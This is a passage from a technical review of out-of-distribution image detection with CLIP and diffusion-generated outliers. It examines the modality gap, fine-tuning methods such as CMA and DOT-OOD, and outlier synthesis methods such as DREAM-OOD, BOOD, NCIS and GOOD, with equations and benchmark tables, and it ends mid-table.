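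It is also unclear whether closing the gap is desirable. When Liang and colleagues shifted the vectors of a trained CLIP model, a smaller gap raised accuracy on satellite images from 54.10% to 56.45%, but a larger gap raised accuracy on CIFAR-10 from 90.13% to 90.81%. *Decipher the Modality Gap in Multimodal Contrastive Learning* cites two studies in which narrowing the gap after training could make a model worse at its tasks.

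### A uniform gap cancels in the softmax

The gap matters less for detection than its size suggests, because the softmax in MCM and NegLabel cancels any shift that all the text vectors share. Adding the same vector to every text vector could therefore close the gap completely without changing any MCM or NegLabel score, as long as the vectors aren't rescaled afterwards. Only scores that use the cosines directly, such as the highest cosine, would change. Closing the gap can help MCM or NegLabel only if it changes the differences between an image's cosines with different texts.

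### Fine-tuning both encoders

Goyal and colleagues introduced FLYP ("finetune like you pretrain") in 2023 to improve classification. It continues CLIP's contrastive training on the known classes, pairing each image with a caption made from its class name and updating both encoders. The text anchors therefore move during training, whereas DREAM-OOD and TagFog keep theirs fixed.

Kim and Hwang (2025), in *Enhanced OoD Detection through Cross-Modal Alignment of Multi-Modal Representations*, found that FLYP leaves the modality gap almost unchanged. They trace this to the form of the loss. For an image $z$ with the correct text $a_y$, in a batch of $B$ texts, it is

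$$\mathcal{L} = -\frac{z \cdot a_y}{\tau} + \log \sum_{j=1}^{B} e^{z \cdot a_j/\tau}$$

The first term pulls the image towards its own text, and the second pushes it away from all the texts, including its own. If every cosine rises by 0.1 at a temperature of 0.01, the first term falls by 10 and the second rises by 10. The loss stays the same, so moving the image and text vectors closer together as a whole doesn't reduce it.

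Kim and Hwang's method, cross-modal alignment (CMA), adds a second loss that rewards high similarity between an image and all the texts in the batch:

$$\mathcal{L}_{\text{align}} = -\log \sum_{j=1}^{B} e^{z \cdot a_j/\tau}$$

They multiply it by a small number $\lambda$ and add a matching term for each text. Because the added term is the negative of the repulsion term, the two combine into

$$\mathcal{L}_{\text{CMA}} = -\frac{z \cdot a_y}{\tau} + (1-\lambda)\log \sum_{j=1}^{B} e^{z \cdot a_j/\tau}$$

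With $\lambda = 0$, this is FLYP. The best value tested was 0.001, which weakens the repulsion by only a tenth of a percent. At that value, raising every cosine by 0.1 lowers the loss by only 0.01, but no other part of the loss counteracts a uniform rise.

The change also affects images that the model already classifies well. The ordinary loss pulls an image towards the correct text with weight $1 - p_y$, where $p_y$ is the probability of that text, so the pull weakens as the model becomes confident. CMA adds a pull of weight $\lambda p_y$, which becomes the stronger of the two once $p_y$ exceeds about 0.999 and continues to move the image towards its text.

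A larger $\lambda$ did not reliably help. Kim and Hwang tried 0.1, 0.01, 0.001 and 0.0005, and 0.001 gave both the highest classification accuracy and the best detection, so they could choose it based on accuracy alone, without seeing any OOD images.

### The energy-based reading

Kim and Hwang derive the added term from an energy-based model, which assigns a low energy to likely combinations of inputs. They set the energy of an image and a text to minus their cosine, which gives the joint probability

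$$q(z, a) = \frac{e^{z \cdot a/\tau}}{Z}$$

where $Z$ makes the total probability 1. The logarithm of this probability splits into two parts:

$$\log q(z, a) = \log q(a \mid z) + \log q(z)$$

CLIP's loss covers the first part, how well an image predicts its text. The second part is how likely the image is, regardless of its text. If each text is the centre of a vMF distribution, then $\log q(z)$ equals $\log \sum_j e^{z \cdot a_j/\tau}$ plus a constant. Up to temperature, this is Liu and colleagues' energy score with cosines as the logits, so CMA trains known images to have a high energy score.

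The equation gives both parts equal weight, which would mean $\lambda = 1$. The repulsion would then disappear, and the model could minimise the loss by mapping every image and text to the same vector. CMA uses $\lambda = 0.001$, which is very far from that case. The derivation explains the form of the added term, but it does not guarantee that the resulting probabilities are accurate or that they will be low for unknown images.

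### How well does CMA detect unknown images?

Kim and Hwang fine-tuned CLIP-B/16, a mid-sized CLIP model, on the whole ImageNet-1k training set. They tested it on the MOS and OpenOOD v1.5 benchmarks, using 10,000 negative labels without NegLabel's grouping step. Each cell gives FPR95 and AUROC in percent. For the last row, they trained only the image encoder and an ordinary classification layer, without any text.

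| Training and score | MOS | OpenOOD, near | OpenOOD, far |
|---|---|---|---|
| Zero-shot, MCM | 43.63 / 90.63 | 83.78 / 69.74 | 44.07 / 90.92 |
| Zero-shot, NegLabel | 27.97 / 93.78 | 75.85 / 74.21 | 26.14 / 94.34 |
| FLYP, MCM | 38.44 / 90.36 | 67.89 / 77.53 | 30.62 / 92.66 |
| FLYP, NegLabel | 26.39 / 93.57 | 63.66 / 81.96 | 21.26 / 94.86 |
| CMA, MCM | 39.18 / 91.43 | 71.96 / 78.56 | 31.25 / 93.72 |
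| CMA, NegLabel | 19.93 / 95.13 | 56.25 / 84.46 | 15.29 / 96.47 |
| Image-only fine-tuning, energy | 49.74 / 87.18 | 54.84 / 86.54 | 35.61 / 91.99 |

CMA has a clear advantage over FLYP only with negative labels. On MOS with NegLabel, its FPR95 is 6.5 points lower than FLYP's. With MCM, its FPR95 is 0.7 points higher, although its AUROC is about a point better. FLYP hardly improves on zero-shot NegLabel on MOS, with a slightly better FPR95 but a slightly worse AUROC.

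Averaged over the two near-OOD test sets, the image-only network does best by both measures, even though it is the worst of the fine-tuned models on far-OOD images. Its lead over CMA comes from SSB-hard, where its FPR95 is 54.21%, against 62.80% for CMA. On NINCO, CMA has the lower FPR95, at 49.70% against 55.47%, and the AUROCs are nearly equal. In these tests, language clearly helps with scenes and textures, but it gives no consistent advantage when the unknown classes resemble the known ones.

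Fine-tuning with CMA also raised ImageNet-1k accuracy from 66.60% to 82.64%. Closing the gap contributed almost nothing to this gain, since FLYP reached 82.58% and image-only fine-tuning 81.44%.

### Did closing the gap cause the improvement?

Kim and Hwang measured the space with two quantities. Their uniformity measure increases with the distance between pairs of vectors:

$$\text{Uniformity} = -\log \mathbb{E}\left[e^{-2\|e_i - e_j\|^2}\right]$$

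Applied only to images and their matching texts, it gives a value that they call Uni-CMM, which falls as the gap closes. The alignment measure compares an image's distance to its own text with its distance to the nearest wrong one:

$$\text{Alignment} = \mathbb{E}\left[\min_j \|z - a_j\|^2 - \|z - a_y\|^2\right]$$

The alignment value is called Align-ID when the wrong texts are the names of other known classes, and Align-OoD when they are OOD texts. For vectors of length 1, it is exactly twice the average difference in cosine similarity.

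The table includes three more methods. CoOp learns the vectors that surround the class name in the prompt and keeps both encoders frozen. LoCoOp is a version of CoOp that also treats irrelevant parts of training images, such as backgrounds, as OOD. m²-mix combines image and text vectors to create wrong matches that are hard to tell from correct ones, and is meant to narrow the gap.

| Model | Uni-CMM | Align-ID | Align-OoD | FPR95 on MOS with NegLabel (%) |
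|---|---|---|---|---|
| Zero-shot | 2.141 | 0.023 | 0.035 | 27.97 |
| CoOp | 2.073 | 0.032 | 0.069 | 26.28 |
| LoCoOp | 2.080 | 0.024 | 0.066 | 37.83 |
| FLYP | 2.124 | 0.052 | 0.068 | 26.39 |
| m²-mix | 1.014 | 0.104 | 0.130 | 24.40 |
| CMA | 0.725 | 0.114 | 0.138 | 19.93 |

The Uni-CMM values are more useful for comparing models than for measuring absolute distances. If all matching pairs were equally far apart, a value of 2.141 would mean a cosine similarity of about 0.46, well above the usual range for CLIP.

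The two methods that narrow the gap most also have the lowest FPR95. Kim and Hwang conclude that a wide gap makes it harder to tell known texts from OOD texts, but a uniform gap cancels in the NegLabel score, so the improvement must come from the correct name's larger margin over the closest OOD text. CMA raised that margin from 0.035 to 0.138, or from 0.0175 to 0.069 in cosine similarity. At NegLabel's temperature of 0.01, this raises the correct name's weight from about 6 times that of the closest OOD text to about 1,000 times.

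One plausible mechanism is that training moves the text vectors of the known class names towards the image vectors, but not those of the negative labels. The same text encoder produces both, but no training pair matches an image with a negative label.

Even this margin cannot explain the result by itself, because Kim and Hwang measured it only for known images. The NegLabel score depends on an image's total similarity to the known names divided by its total similarity to the negative labels. If training raises the cosines with known names by 0.05 relative to the negative labels, for known and unknown images alike, every ratio grows by the same factor, $e^5$ or about 148, so the ranking of the images, FPR95 and AUROC do not change. Detection improves only if known images gain more than unknown ones, and measuring the same margin on OOD images would test whether they do.

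The other rows of the table support this caution. CoOp, LoCoOp and FLYP have nearly the same margin over OOD texts, but LoCoOp's FPR95 is more than 11 points higher than the other two's. CMA's margin is only slightly wider than m²-mix's, but its FPR95 is 4.5 points lower. The models must therefore handle unknown images differently.

CoOp also weakens the case that a narrow gap is necessary. Its default version, trained on 16 images per class, has a gap almost as wide as the original CLIP model's. When Kim and Hwang trained CoOp on 256 images per class, it reached an AUROC of 95.16% on MOS with NegLabel, almost the same as CMA's 95.13%. Its FPR95 was still worse (24.23% against 19.93%), as was its classification accuracy (72.96%). Kim and Hwang do not report the gap for this version, so its learned prompts may have narrowed the gap somewhat.

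### Alignment, repulsion and optimal transport

Lu, Guo and colleagues (2026) tested alignment and separation as distinct losses in *A Novel Fine-Tuned CLIP-OOD Detection Method with Double Loss Constraint*. Their method, DOT-OOD, fine-tunes the deeper layers of both CLIP encoders on a few images per class. They were concerned that CLIP's image encoder often responds to backgrounds and other irrelevant parts of a picture.

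DOT-OOD adds two losses to cross-entropy. The alignment loss is 1 minus the cosine between an image vector and the text vector of its class. The repulsion loss is the average absolute cosine between image vectors of different classes, so it is lowest when they are at right angles. Unlike the softmax loss, the alignment loss keeps falling until the image vector points in exactly the same direction as its text vector.

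Both losses use an image vector modified by optimal transport, a technique for moving weight from one distribution to another at the lowest total cost. Here it moves weight from the entries of the image vector $v$ to those of the text vector $t$, and the cost of moving from position $i$ to position $j$ is $1 - v_i t_j$. The method uses the resulting table of weights $T$ to compute $T^\top v$, then rescales this vector to length 1.

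It is hard to see from these formulas why the step should help. A typical entry in a 512-dimensional unit vector has a magnitude of about 0.04, so nearly all the costs are close to 1. The method also smooths the weights, which should make them almost uniform, and completely uniform weights would turn every image vector into one whose entries are all equal. A few unusually large entries could make the result less uniform.

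In the experiments, however, the step made a large difference. With 16 images per class, the averages on the four MOS test sets were:

| Training | FPR95 (%) | AUROC (%) | Accuracy (%) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Cross-entropy only | 18.55 | 95.39 | 71.99 |
| With alignment | 18.49 | 95.39 | 72.40 |
| With repulsion | 15.90 | 96.21 | 73.86 |
| With both | 14.09 | 96.57 | 74.04 |
| With both, without optimal transport | 23.66 | 94.04 | 69.39 |

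Alignment alone has almost no effect. Repulsion lowers FPR95 by 2.7 points, and adding alignment lowers it by another 1.8. This resembles the CIDER measurements, in which the distance between classes changed far more than the tightness of each class. Without optimal transport, the two losses together do worse than cross-entropy alone, so pulling images directly onto their text anchors does not reliably help.

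Lu and colleagues highlight an improvement of more than 10 points over Local-Prompt, a competing method with an FPR95 of 24.52%. Most of that lead comes from DOT-OOD's score, CSP, which extends NegLabel by adding modified names of broad categories to the negative labels. CSP already reaches 17.51% without any fine-tuning. The effect of fine-tuning is clearer with NegLabel as the score, where it lowers FPR95 from 25.40% to 16.06%. It also helps with MCM, which uses no negative labels, lowering FPR95 from 42.61% to 32.93%. However, Lu and colleagues do not measure the modality gap, so we cannot tell from these results whether a narrower gap was responsible.

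The gains almost disappear on a harder test, which uses ten ImageNet categories as the known classes and twenty similar ones as the unknown classes. DOT-OOD has an FPR95 of 3.10%, compared with 3.30% for CSP without fine-tuning.

### Are text vectors the wrong anchors altogether?

CMA and DOT-OOD try to bring images and text closer together. *Respecting Modality Gap in Post-hoc Out-of-distribution Detection*, by Hu, Peng and colleagues, instead proposes replacing the text vectors with vectors learned from images. Its argument begins with an ideal case in which labelled images are available and the image encoder stays fixed. The best reference vector for class $c$, which the paper calls a visual prototype, then has the form

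$$w_c^* \propto \sum_{i \in c} (1 - \pi_{ic})\, z_i - \sum_{i \notin c} \pi_{ic}\, z_i$$

where $\pi_{ic}$ is the probability that image $i$ gets for class $c$. The prototype is a weighted sum of image vectors. It therefore lies in their span $\mathcal{S}$, the set of all vectors that such sums can produce.

A text vector $a_c$ may have a part outside that span. Since the prototype has no such part, only the projection of $a_c$ onto $\mathcal{S}$ can match it, which leads to the bound

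$$\sum_c \|a_c - w_c^*\|^2 \ge \sum_c 2\big(1 - \|\text{Proj}_{\mathcal{S}}(a_c)\|\big)$$

For example, if a text vector's projection has length 0.8, its squared distance from the prototype is at least 0.4. Hu and colleagues conclude that better prompts alone cannot remove the mismatch.

The theorem is correct as a statement about distance, but it is weaker evidence about detection than the paper suggests. The bound is zero whenever the text vectors lie in the span of the image vectors. CLIP-B/16 produces 512-dimensional vectors, so any 512 images with linearly independent vectors span the whole space. The bound is therefore informative only if the vectors of ImageNet's more than one million training images all lie in a smaller subspace, which the theorem does not establish.

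The bound also does not measure the most obvious damage text anchors do, which occurs when they point in the wrong direction within the span. Any part of a text vector outside the span is at right angles to every image vector in it, so it contributes nothing to the cosines with those images, though it does shorten the part that remains inside the span. It can also affect the cosines with other images, including unknown ones.

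### Learning prototypes from the test images

The practical method of Hu and colleagues doesn't depend on the theorem. It uses no training images and updates its prototypes as test images arrive:

1. The text vectors of the known classes and of 10,000 negative labels serve as the starting prototypes.
2. Each new image gets an ordinary NegLabel score. A score of at least 0.95 marks it as probably known, and one of at most 0.05 as probably unknown.
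3. A probably known image updates the prototypes of the known classes, and a probably unknown one updates those that began as negative labels. Images with scores in between change nothing.
4. The NegLabel formula, with the updated prototypes in place of the text vectors, gives the final score.

The updates make the prototypes reproduce CLIP's predictions for the image. Which images the method learns from and what it learns therefore still depend on text. If NegLabel confidently mistook a wolf for a known class, the update would move the prototypes of the known classes towards wolves.

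Hu and colleagues also try to prove that the average loss approaches that of the best fixed prototypes. Their proof assumes that rescaling vectors to length 1 never moves them further apart, which is false for vectors shorter than 1. Even without this error, the proof would only guarantee agreement with CLIP's predictions, which can be wrong.

The measured results, given as FPR95 and AUROC in percent with ImageNet-1k as the known classes, are strong. AdaNeg, here combined with NegLabel, is an earlier method that adapts the negative labels to the test images.

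| Method | MOS | OpenOOD, near | OpenOOD, far |
|---|---|---|---|
| NegLabel | 25.40 / 94.21 | 69.45 / 75.18 | 23.73 / 94.85 |
| AdaNeg with NegLabel | 18.92 / 96.66 | 67.51 / 76.70 | 17.31 / 96.43 |
| Hu and colleagues | 12.79 / 97.75 | 52.86 / 85.80 | 13.22 / 97.67 |

The method also beats CMA on all three, without fine-tuning. On the near-OOD sets it has a lower FPR95 than image-only fine-tuning (52.86% against 54.84%) but a slightly lower AUROC (85.80% against 86.54%).

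However, unlike CMA, the method has the advantage of learning from unknown images during the test. In the main experiments, those images come from one dataset at a time, so the method can learn from the first few thousand plant photographs what the rest look like. *DynProto* (2026), which also builds prototypes for unknown images, provides evidence that this information is useful. For most known classes, the easily detected OOD images that CLIP assigned to the class were more similar to the hard-to-detect ones than to real images of the class.

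Hu and colleagues checked whether the order of the images matters. FPR95 rose only from 12.79% to 13.28% when all the known images came first, and to 13.75% when all the unknown images did. When the four unknown datasets followed one another without a reset, FPR95 stayed between 12.60% and 13.50%. But these tests contain thousands of unknown images of each kind. If unknown images were rare and each differed from the last, a detector would have much less to learn from.

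A version without negative labels gives a cleaner test of whether visual prototypes are better than text anchors. It updates the prototypes of the known classes using images with high MCM scores and learns no prototypes for unknown images. Its average FPR95 on MOS was 30.48%, against 43.93% for MCM. The improvement varied widely by dataset. FPR95 fell from 32.20% to 7.45% on iNaturalist but only from 46.20% to 44.17% on Places, where AUROC worsened from 90.31% to 88.61%. Hu and colleagues fixed the temperature at 0.01 for all their experiments, whereas MCM normally uses 1, so the new prototypes may not account for the whole difference.

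## How is the space used to generate artificial outliers?

A classifier can learn to recognise unfamiliar images by training on outliers, which are images that show none of its classes. Collecting them is laborious because people have to check that no known class appears. Some earlier methods therefore created artificial outliers as vectors in the classifier's feature space, and TagFog creates them by shuffling squares of training images. DREAM-OOD uses its text-aligned space to generate new images with Stable Diffusion.

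An image generator given the prompt "a photo of a dog" produces a dog, but no obvious prompt produces something that is almost a dog. Du and colleagues argue that the most useful outliers lie at the boundary of the known data and are nearly impossible to describe in words. Their second stage therefore puts a vector into the prompt in place of a word.

### From an embedding to a picture

Stable Diffusion starts from random noise and removes the noise in many small steps, guided by vectors from CLIP's text encoder. To make an outlier for the class "dog", DREAM-OOD does the following:

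1. The aligned encoder computes normalised embeddings for all training images.
2. Each embedding gets a distance to its $k$-th nearest neighbour among the others. A dog embedding with a large distance has few similar training images, so the method treats it as a boundary point.
3. The method draws many samples around the boundary point $z_i$ from a Gaussian distribution, $v \sim \mathcal{N}(z_i, \sigma^2 I)$.
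4. It keeps the sample with the largest nearest-neighbour distance to the training embeddings.
5. It rescales this vector to match the length of the text vector for "dog".
6. The new vector replaces the one for "dog" in the prompt, and Stable Diffusion draws the picture.

The distance is Sun and colleagues' nearest-neighbour score with its sign reversed, so the method selects vectors that would count as OOD under this score.

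Stable Diffusion was trained to generate images from the vectors of one particular text encoder. The directions in an ordinary classifier's latent space have no connection with those vectors, so an embedding from such a classifier could not replace the word in this way, even if it had the right number of entries. Alignment trains the image embeddings to point towards the text vectors, so an embedding near the "dog" anchor should make the generator produce something like a dog, and one slightly further away something less like a dog.

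But the alignment loss doesn't guarantee a good match with the generator, because the loss is unaffected by whatever all the anchors have in common, while the generator receives the whole vector. *Non-Linear Outlier Synthesis for Out-of-Distribution Detection* raises a similar objection, that a vector that is typical in the encoder's space may produce an atypical image, and vice versa.

The DREAM-ID variant provides some evidence that the decoding works. It starts from embeddings in dense regions, adds less noise, and uses the resulting pictures as extra training examples of the class. With 100,000 such pictures, accuracy on ImageNet-100 rose from 87.28% to 88.46%, compared with 87.74% for pictures from ordinary prompts. The embeddings therefore seem to contain useful information that the class name does not.

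### How much noise?

The noise variance $\sigma^2$ determines how far an outlier is from the known class. Du and colleagues tried values from 0.02 to 0.06, as well as 0.2, and got the best AUROC at 0.03. At 0.2, the generated images were far-OOD and did not help the classifier learn a tight boundary. Changing $k$ between 100 and 500 made little difference.

These values are puzzling if $\sigma^2$ is a variance. Stable Diffusion's text vectors have 768 entries, so noise with a variance of 0.03 has a typical length of $\sqrt{768 \times 0.03} \approx 4.8$, nearly five times the length of the embedding. The noisy embedding would have a cosine similarity of only about 0.2 with the original, so the choice of boundary point would hardly matter. If 0.03 is instead the standard deviation, the noise has a length of about 0.83 and the cosine similarity is about 0.77. Du and colleagues call the parameter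 a variance, but a standard deviation fits better with the gradual change they observed as they increased the noise.

DREAM-ID worked best at a noise value of 0.01. At 0.03, the best value for outliers, its accuracy on the ordinary test set was 87.28%, the same as without any extra images. This would make sense if images made with that much noise were no longer good examples of their class, although DREAM-ID also starts from different embeddings.

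### Training a classifier on the pictures

Du and colleagues generated 1,000 outliers per class, or 100,000 in total, and trained a new ResNet-34 classifier on them together with the ordinary training images. The classifier's logits give an energy $E$, and a small three-layer network $\phi$ converts this number into a score $s(x) = \phi(E(x))$. The outlier loss is

$$\mathcal{L}_{\text{ood}} = \mathbb{E}_{x \sim \text{outliers}}\big[\log(1 + e^{s(x)})\big] + \mathbb{E}_{x \sim \text{ID}}\big[\log(1 + e^{-s(x)})\big]$$

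This is the standard loss for a two-way classifier. It is low when known images have high scores and outliers have low ones. A score of 2 gives a loss of 0.13 for a known image and 2.13 for an outlier. The total loss is ordinary cross-entropy plus $\beta$ times the outlier loss, with $\beta = 1$ for ImageNet-100 and 2.5 for CIFAR-100. At test time, $s(x)$ is the OOD score.

This detector does not use the text-aligned encoder, so DREAM-OOD's results do not measure how well the text-aligned space separates known from unknown images. A space with poor separation could still yield useful pictures, and much of their content comes from Stable Diffusion, which was trained on five billion image-caption pairs.

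The procedure is also slow. On ImageNet-100, training the aligned encoder took about 8.2 hours, generating the outlier images 10.1 hours and training the final classifier 8.5 hours, for a total of about 26.8 hours. Training an ordinary classifier took 8.2 hours.

### How well did DREAM-OOD work?

In 2023, DREAM-OOD had the best averages in its own comparison on ImageNet-100, but only by a small margin. The table shows FPR95 in percent, with average AUROC in the last column. NPOS, an earlier method, also samples outliers around boundary points but uses the vectors directly, without generating images.

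| Method | iNaturalist | Places | SUN | Textures | Average FPR95 | Average AUROC |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| k-nearest neighbours | 28.67 | 65.83 | 58.08 | 12.92 | 41.38 | 91.20 |
| ReAct | 22.40 | 45.10 | 37.90 | 59.30 | 41.17 | 91.64 |
| NPOS | 53.84 | 59.66 | 53.54 | 8.98 | 44.00 | 89.04 |
| DREAM-OOD | 24.10 | 39.87 | 36.88 | 53.99 | 38.76 | 92.02 |

ReAct needs no outliers, yet it was only 2.4 points worse than DREAM-OOD in FPR95 and 0.4 points worse in AUROC. Du and colleagues call NPOS the best baseline and highlight DREAM-OOD's 19.79-point lead over it on Places. But ReAct did much better than NPOS on that test set, trailing DREAM-OOD by 5.2 points.

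Textures was DREAM-OOD's weakest test set, with an FPR95 of 53.99% against 8.98% for NPOS. The generated pictures may not resemble textures, but DREAM-OOD's energy-based score is probably also a cause. On a classifier trained without outliers, the energy score had an FPR95 of 63.80% on Textures, while the nearest-neighbour score, which uses distances between embeddings, had 12.92%.

The improvement was larger on CIFAR-100, where DREAM-OOD reached 40.31% FPR95 and 90.15% AUROC, compared with 46.68% and 85.90% for NPOS. The results varied by test set. DREAM-OOD accepted only 1.10% of the iSUN scenes but 58.75% of the house numbers, of which NPOS accepted 11.14%. Classification accuracy was 78.94% on CIFAR-100 and 87.54% on ImageNet-100, both 0.1 points below the ordinary classifier.

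### Does it matter how the outliers are made?

Du and colleagues compared their sampling method with four simpler ways of choosing what Stable Diffusion generates, using the same number of images for each.

| What goes into the prompt | CIFAR-100, FPR95 (%) | CIFAR-100, AUROC (%) | ImageNet-100, AUROC (%) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Class-name vector plus random noise | 45.33 | 88.83 | 89.91 |
| Class-name vector plus noise trained to move away from known images | 48.05 | 87.72 | 91.45 |
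| Average of two class-name vectors | 43.36 | 87.09 | 90.82 |
| Names of classes outside the known set | 49.89 | 85.87 | 87.84 |
| DREAM-OOD | 40.31 | 90.15 | 92.02 |

Adding random noise to the text vector is the most informative alternative to compare with DREAM-OOD because it doesn't need an aligned image encoder. DREAM-OOD's AUROC was higher than this method's by 1.3 points on CIFAR-100 and 2.1 points on ImageNet-100. Starting from image embeddings seems to help, though DREAM-OOD also keeps only the most distant samples, which may account for some of the difference.

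Pictures of real but unknown classes did worst. For ImageNet-100, Du and colleagues used the names of the other 900 ImageNet classes and got an AUROC of 87.84%, lower than the 89.46% that the energy score achieved without any outliers.

The results only partly support Du and colleagues' explanation that DREAM-OOD does better because its outliers lie near the boundary of the known data. Trained noise produced images unrelated to the known classes, yet its AUROC on ImageNet-100 was within 0.6 points of DREAM-OOD's, which had a standard deviation of 0.4 points over three runs.

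For CIFAR-100, Du and colleagues also trained the same kind of classifier on 300,000 real outliers, which are images that show none of the known classes. It had an FPR95 of 54.32% and an AUROC of 91.34%. DREAM-OOD, with a third as many outliers, was 14 points better on the first measure and 1.2 points worse on the second. Du and colleagues conclude that generated outliers can match or even outperform real ones. The generated outliers did better at the threshold that accepts 95% of known images, but the real ones gave a slightly better ranking over all pairs of known and unknown images.

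### Pushing features across a decision boundary

*BOOD* keeps DREAM-OOD's aligned encoder but searches for points where the predicted class changes. It assigns each embedding to the class with the most similar text anchor. DREAM-OOD instead searches for regions where training images are sparse, which are not necessarily near a class boundary.

To find them, it repeatedly moves an embedding $z$ of class $y$ in a direction that raises the classification loss:

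$$z \leftarrow z + \alpha \cdot \text{sign}\big(\nabla_z\, \ell(f(z), y)\big)$$

Each step changes every entry of the embedding by $\alpha$, up or down. *BOOD* measures an embedding's distance to the decision boundary by the number of steps before the prediction changes. It selects the closest embeddings, pushes them across the boundary and continues for a few more steps. Stable Diffusion then generates images from the resulting embeddings, as before.

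These pictures may not show unknown classes. If a dog embedding crosses into the region of "wolf", and wolf is also a known class, the generator might draw a wolf. When Du and colleagues averaged the text vectors of two classes, they often got pictures of known classes. *BOOD* depends on embeddings near the boundary producing ambiguous pictures, but too many extra steps could carry them well into the other class.

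On CIFAR-100, *BOOD* nevertheless did much better than DREAM-OOD. Average FPR95 fell from 40.31% to 10.67%, and AUROC rose from 90.15% to 97.42%. On the house numbers, FPR95 fell from 58.75% to 5.42%. Accuracy was slightly lower, at 78.03%. On ImageNet-100, however, FPR95 improved only from 38.76% to 35.37% and AUROC from 92.02% to 92.44%, and *BOOD* still accepted 51.88% of the textures as in-distribution.

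### Fitting a vector to each image

*Non-Linear Outlier Synthesis for Out-of-Distribution Detection* calls its method NCIS and replaces the aligned encoder with a separate search for each training image. The search looks for the prompt vector $e$ with which Stable Diffusion best predicts the noise added to that image:

$$\min_e\; \mathbb{E}_{t,\epsilon}\, \big\|\epsilon - \epsilon_\theta(\hat{x}_t, t, e)\big\|^2$$

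Here $\hat{x}_t$ is the image with noise $\epsilon$ added, and $\epsilon_\theta$ is the generator's prediction of that noise. The search starts from the text vector of the image's label and stops after three updates, which keeps the result close to the label. For CIFAR-100, the searches took about 13 hours on eight high-end GPUs.

NCIS then has to find the edge of each class. The vectors of a class may form a curved shape, which a Gaussian distribution would describe poorly. NCIS therefore trains an invertible network that maps the vectors of each class to a simpler space, where some coordinates stay close to zero for every image of the class. NCIS fits a Gaussian distribution there, samples unlikely points, and converts them back into prompt vectors with the inverse of the network.

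NCIS reached 10.84% FPR95 and 97.48% AUROC on CIFAR-100, almost the same as *BOOD*. On ImageNet-100 it reached 33.89% and 93.32%, slightly better than *BOOD*. An experiment on CIFAR-100 with only 6,400 outliers breaks the improvement down:

| Resizing of the pictures | Sampling of outliers | Vectors | Average FPR95 (%) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Nearest pixel | Around boundary points | DREAM-OOD's | 48.8 |
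| Bilinear | Around boundary points | DREAM-OOD's | 33.5 |
| Bilinear | Linear model | DREAM-OOD's | 29.5 |
| Bilinear | Linear model | Fitted to each image | 20.2 |
| Bilinear | Invertible network | Fitted to each image | 18.6 |
| Random choice of both | Invertible network | Fitted to each image | 12.8 |

The largest single gain, 15.3 points, came from changing the method for shrinking the generated pictures to CIFAR's 32 by 32 pixels. Nearest-pixel resizing copies single pixels, while bilinear resizing blends neighbouring ones. Performance dropped sharply when the training and test images were resized by different methods. The detector had apparently learned to recognise traces of the resizing, and the paper concludes that such detectors rely more on low-level image statistics than on meaning.

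This makes the CIFAR-100 results hard to interpret. Both BOOD and NCIS improved on DREAM-OOD by about 30 points there, but by only 3 to 5 points on ImageNet-100, where the pictures need much less shrinking. Differences in image processing might explain part of the gap.

The most direct test of the aligned encoder is replacing DREAM-OOD's vectors with vectors fitted to each image while keeping the resizing and sampling fixed. This lowered FPR95 from 29.5% to 20.2%, so text alignment is not necessary for useful outliers and was not the best way to obtain them in this experiment.

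The choice of classifier also had a large effect. On ImageNet-100, replacing ResNet-34 with ConvNeXt, a larger modern network, lowered NCIS's average FPR95 from 34.9% to 22.2%. This reduction is more than twice NCIS's improvement over DREAM-OOD when both used ResNet-34.

### Outliers that are never drawn

Stable Diffusion removes noise from a compressed version of the picture and converts it into pixels only at the end. Researchers call this compressed version a latent too, but it is unrelated to the text-aligned latent space. Gao, He and Pu (2024), in *Enhancing OOD Detection Using Latent Diffusion*, skip the conversion and train on the latents. Their method, OAL, needs only 300 latents, which take half an hour to generate.

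OAL finds boundary points much as DREAM-OOD does, but in the features of a vision transformer that already classifies the known classes well. The paper describes no step that aligns these features with text, so there is little reason to expect the generator to produce sensible images from them. A smaller network then learns from the outliers through a loss that makes its features for known images statistically independent of the outlier features. It also learns to match the transformer's outputs and features through distillation.

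On CIFAR-100, OAL averaged an FPR95 of 51.30% and an AUROC of 83.36%, compared with 55.83% and 80.85% for the energy score of an ordinary classifier. OAL's code builds on OpenOOD, so these FPR95 values may follow that suite's reversed definition and are only safe to compare with one another. The six test sets also include the two near-OOD collections, which DREAM-OOD was not tested on.

OAL's own ablation suggests that the outliers contributed little:

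| Training | FPR95 (%) | AUROC (%) |
|---|---|---|
| Ordinary | 55.83 | 80.85 |
| Outliers only | 55.93 | 80.12 |
| Distillation only | 51.45 | 83.50 |
| Both, average of three runs | 51.30 | 83.36 |
| Both, best run | 47.00 | 84.91 |

The paper bases its case for the generated latents on the best run, but on average over three runs, the full method performed no better than distillation alone.

### Guiding the generator with a classifier

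DREAM-OOD, *BOOD* and NCIS all change a vector in the prompt, then use the generator to make an image from it. Gao, Liu and colleagues (2025), in *GOOD*, raise two objections to this approach. First, a small change to the vector can change the picture greatly and unpredictably, so some outliers no longer resemble the class while others are indistinguishable from known images. Second, changing the vector mostly changes what the picture shows, whereas real unfamiliar images may also differ in style or setting.

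GOOD needs no text-aligned encoder. It leaves the prompt unchanged, for example "a high-quality image of a hen", and steers the drawing process. At each step, it predicts the finished picture from the generator's current noisy one, passes this prediction to an ordinary classifier of the known classes, and computes how the picture would have to change to look less familiar. It then shifts the picture slightly in that direction before the next step. Depending on the picture, the shift is chosen either to lower the classifier's energy score or to increase the distance to the $k$-th nearest training embedding.

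The size of the shifts controls how unusual the pictures become. Gao and colleagues use a wide range of sizes rather than looking for a single best one, so the outliers vary from nearly familiar to clearly strange. They generate 23,000 pictures, fewer than a quarter of DREAM-OOD's 100,000, but each takes about 5.7 times as long to generate as a picture without guidance.

GOOD's headline result on ImageNet-100 is an FPR95 of 17.68% and an AUROC of 96.30%, far ahead of the other methods. Much of that lead comes from a new test score:

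$$S(x) = w\, D(x) + (1-w)\, \hat{E}(x), \qquad w = 1 - e^{-a\, \text{KL}(q_{\text{test}} \,\|\, q_{\text{ID}})}$$

Here $D$ is the nearest-neighbour distance, $\hat{E}$ is the rescaled energy, and a high score means that the image is probably unknown. The weight $w$ depends on the Kullback-Leibler divergence between the distribution of distances in the whole test set and that of known images. The detector therefore needs the whole test set before it can score any image. If unknown images were rare, the two distributions would hardly differ, $w$ would be close to zero, and the score would depend almost entirely on energy.

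The ablation in *GOOD* separates the effect of the pictures from that of the score. With an energy score alone, the ImageNet-100 results are much closer to the earlier ones:

| Method | FPR95 (%) | AUROC (%) |
|---|---|---|
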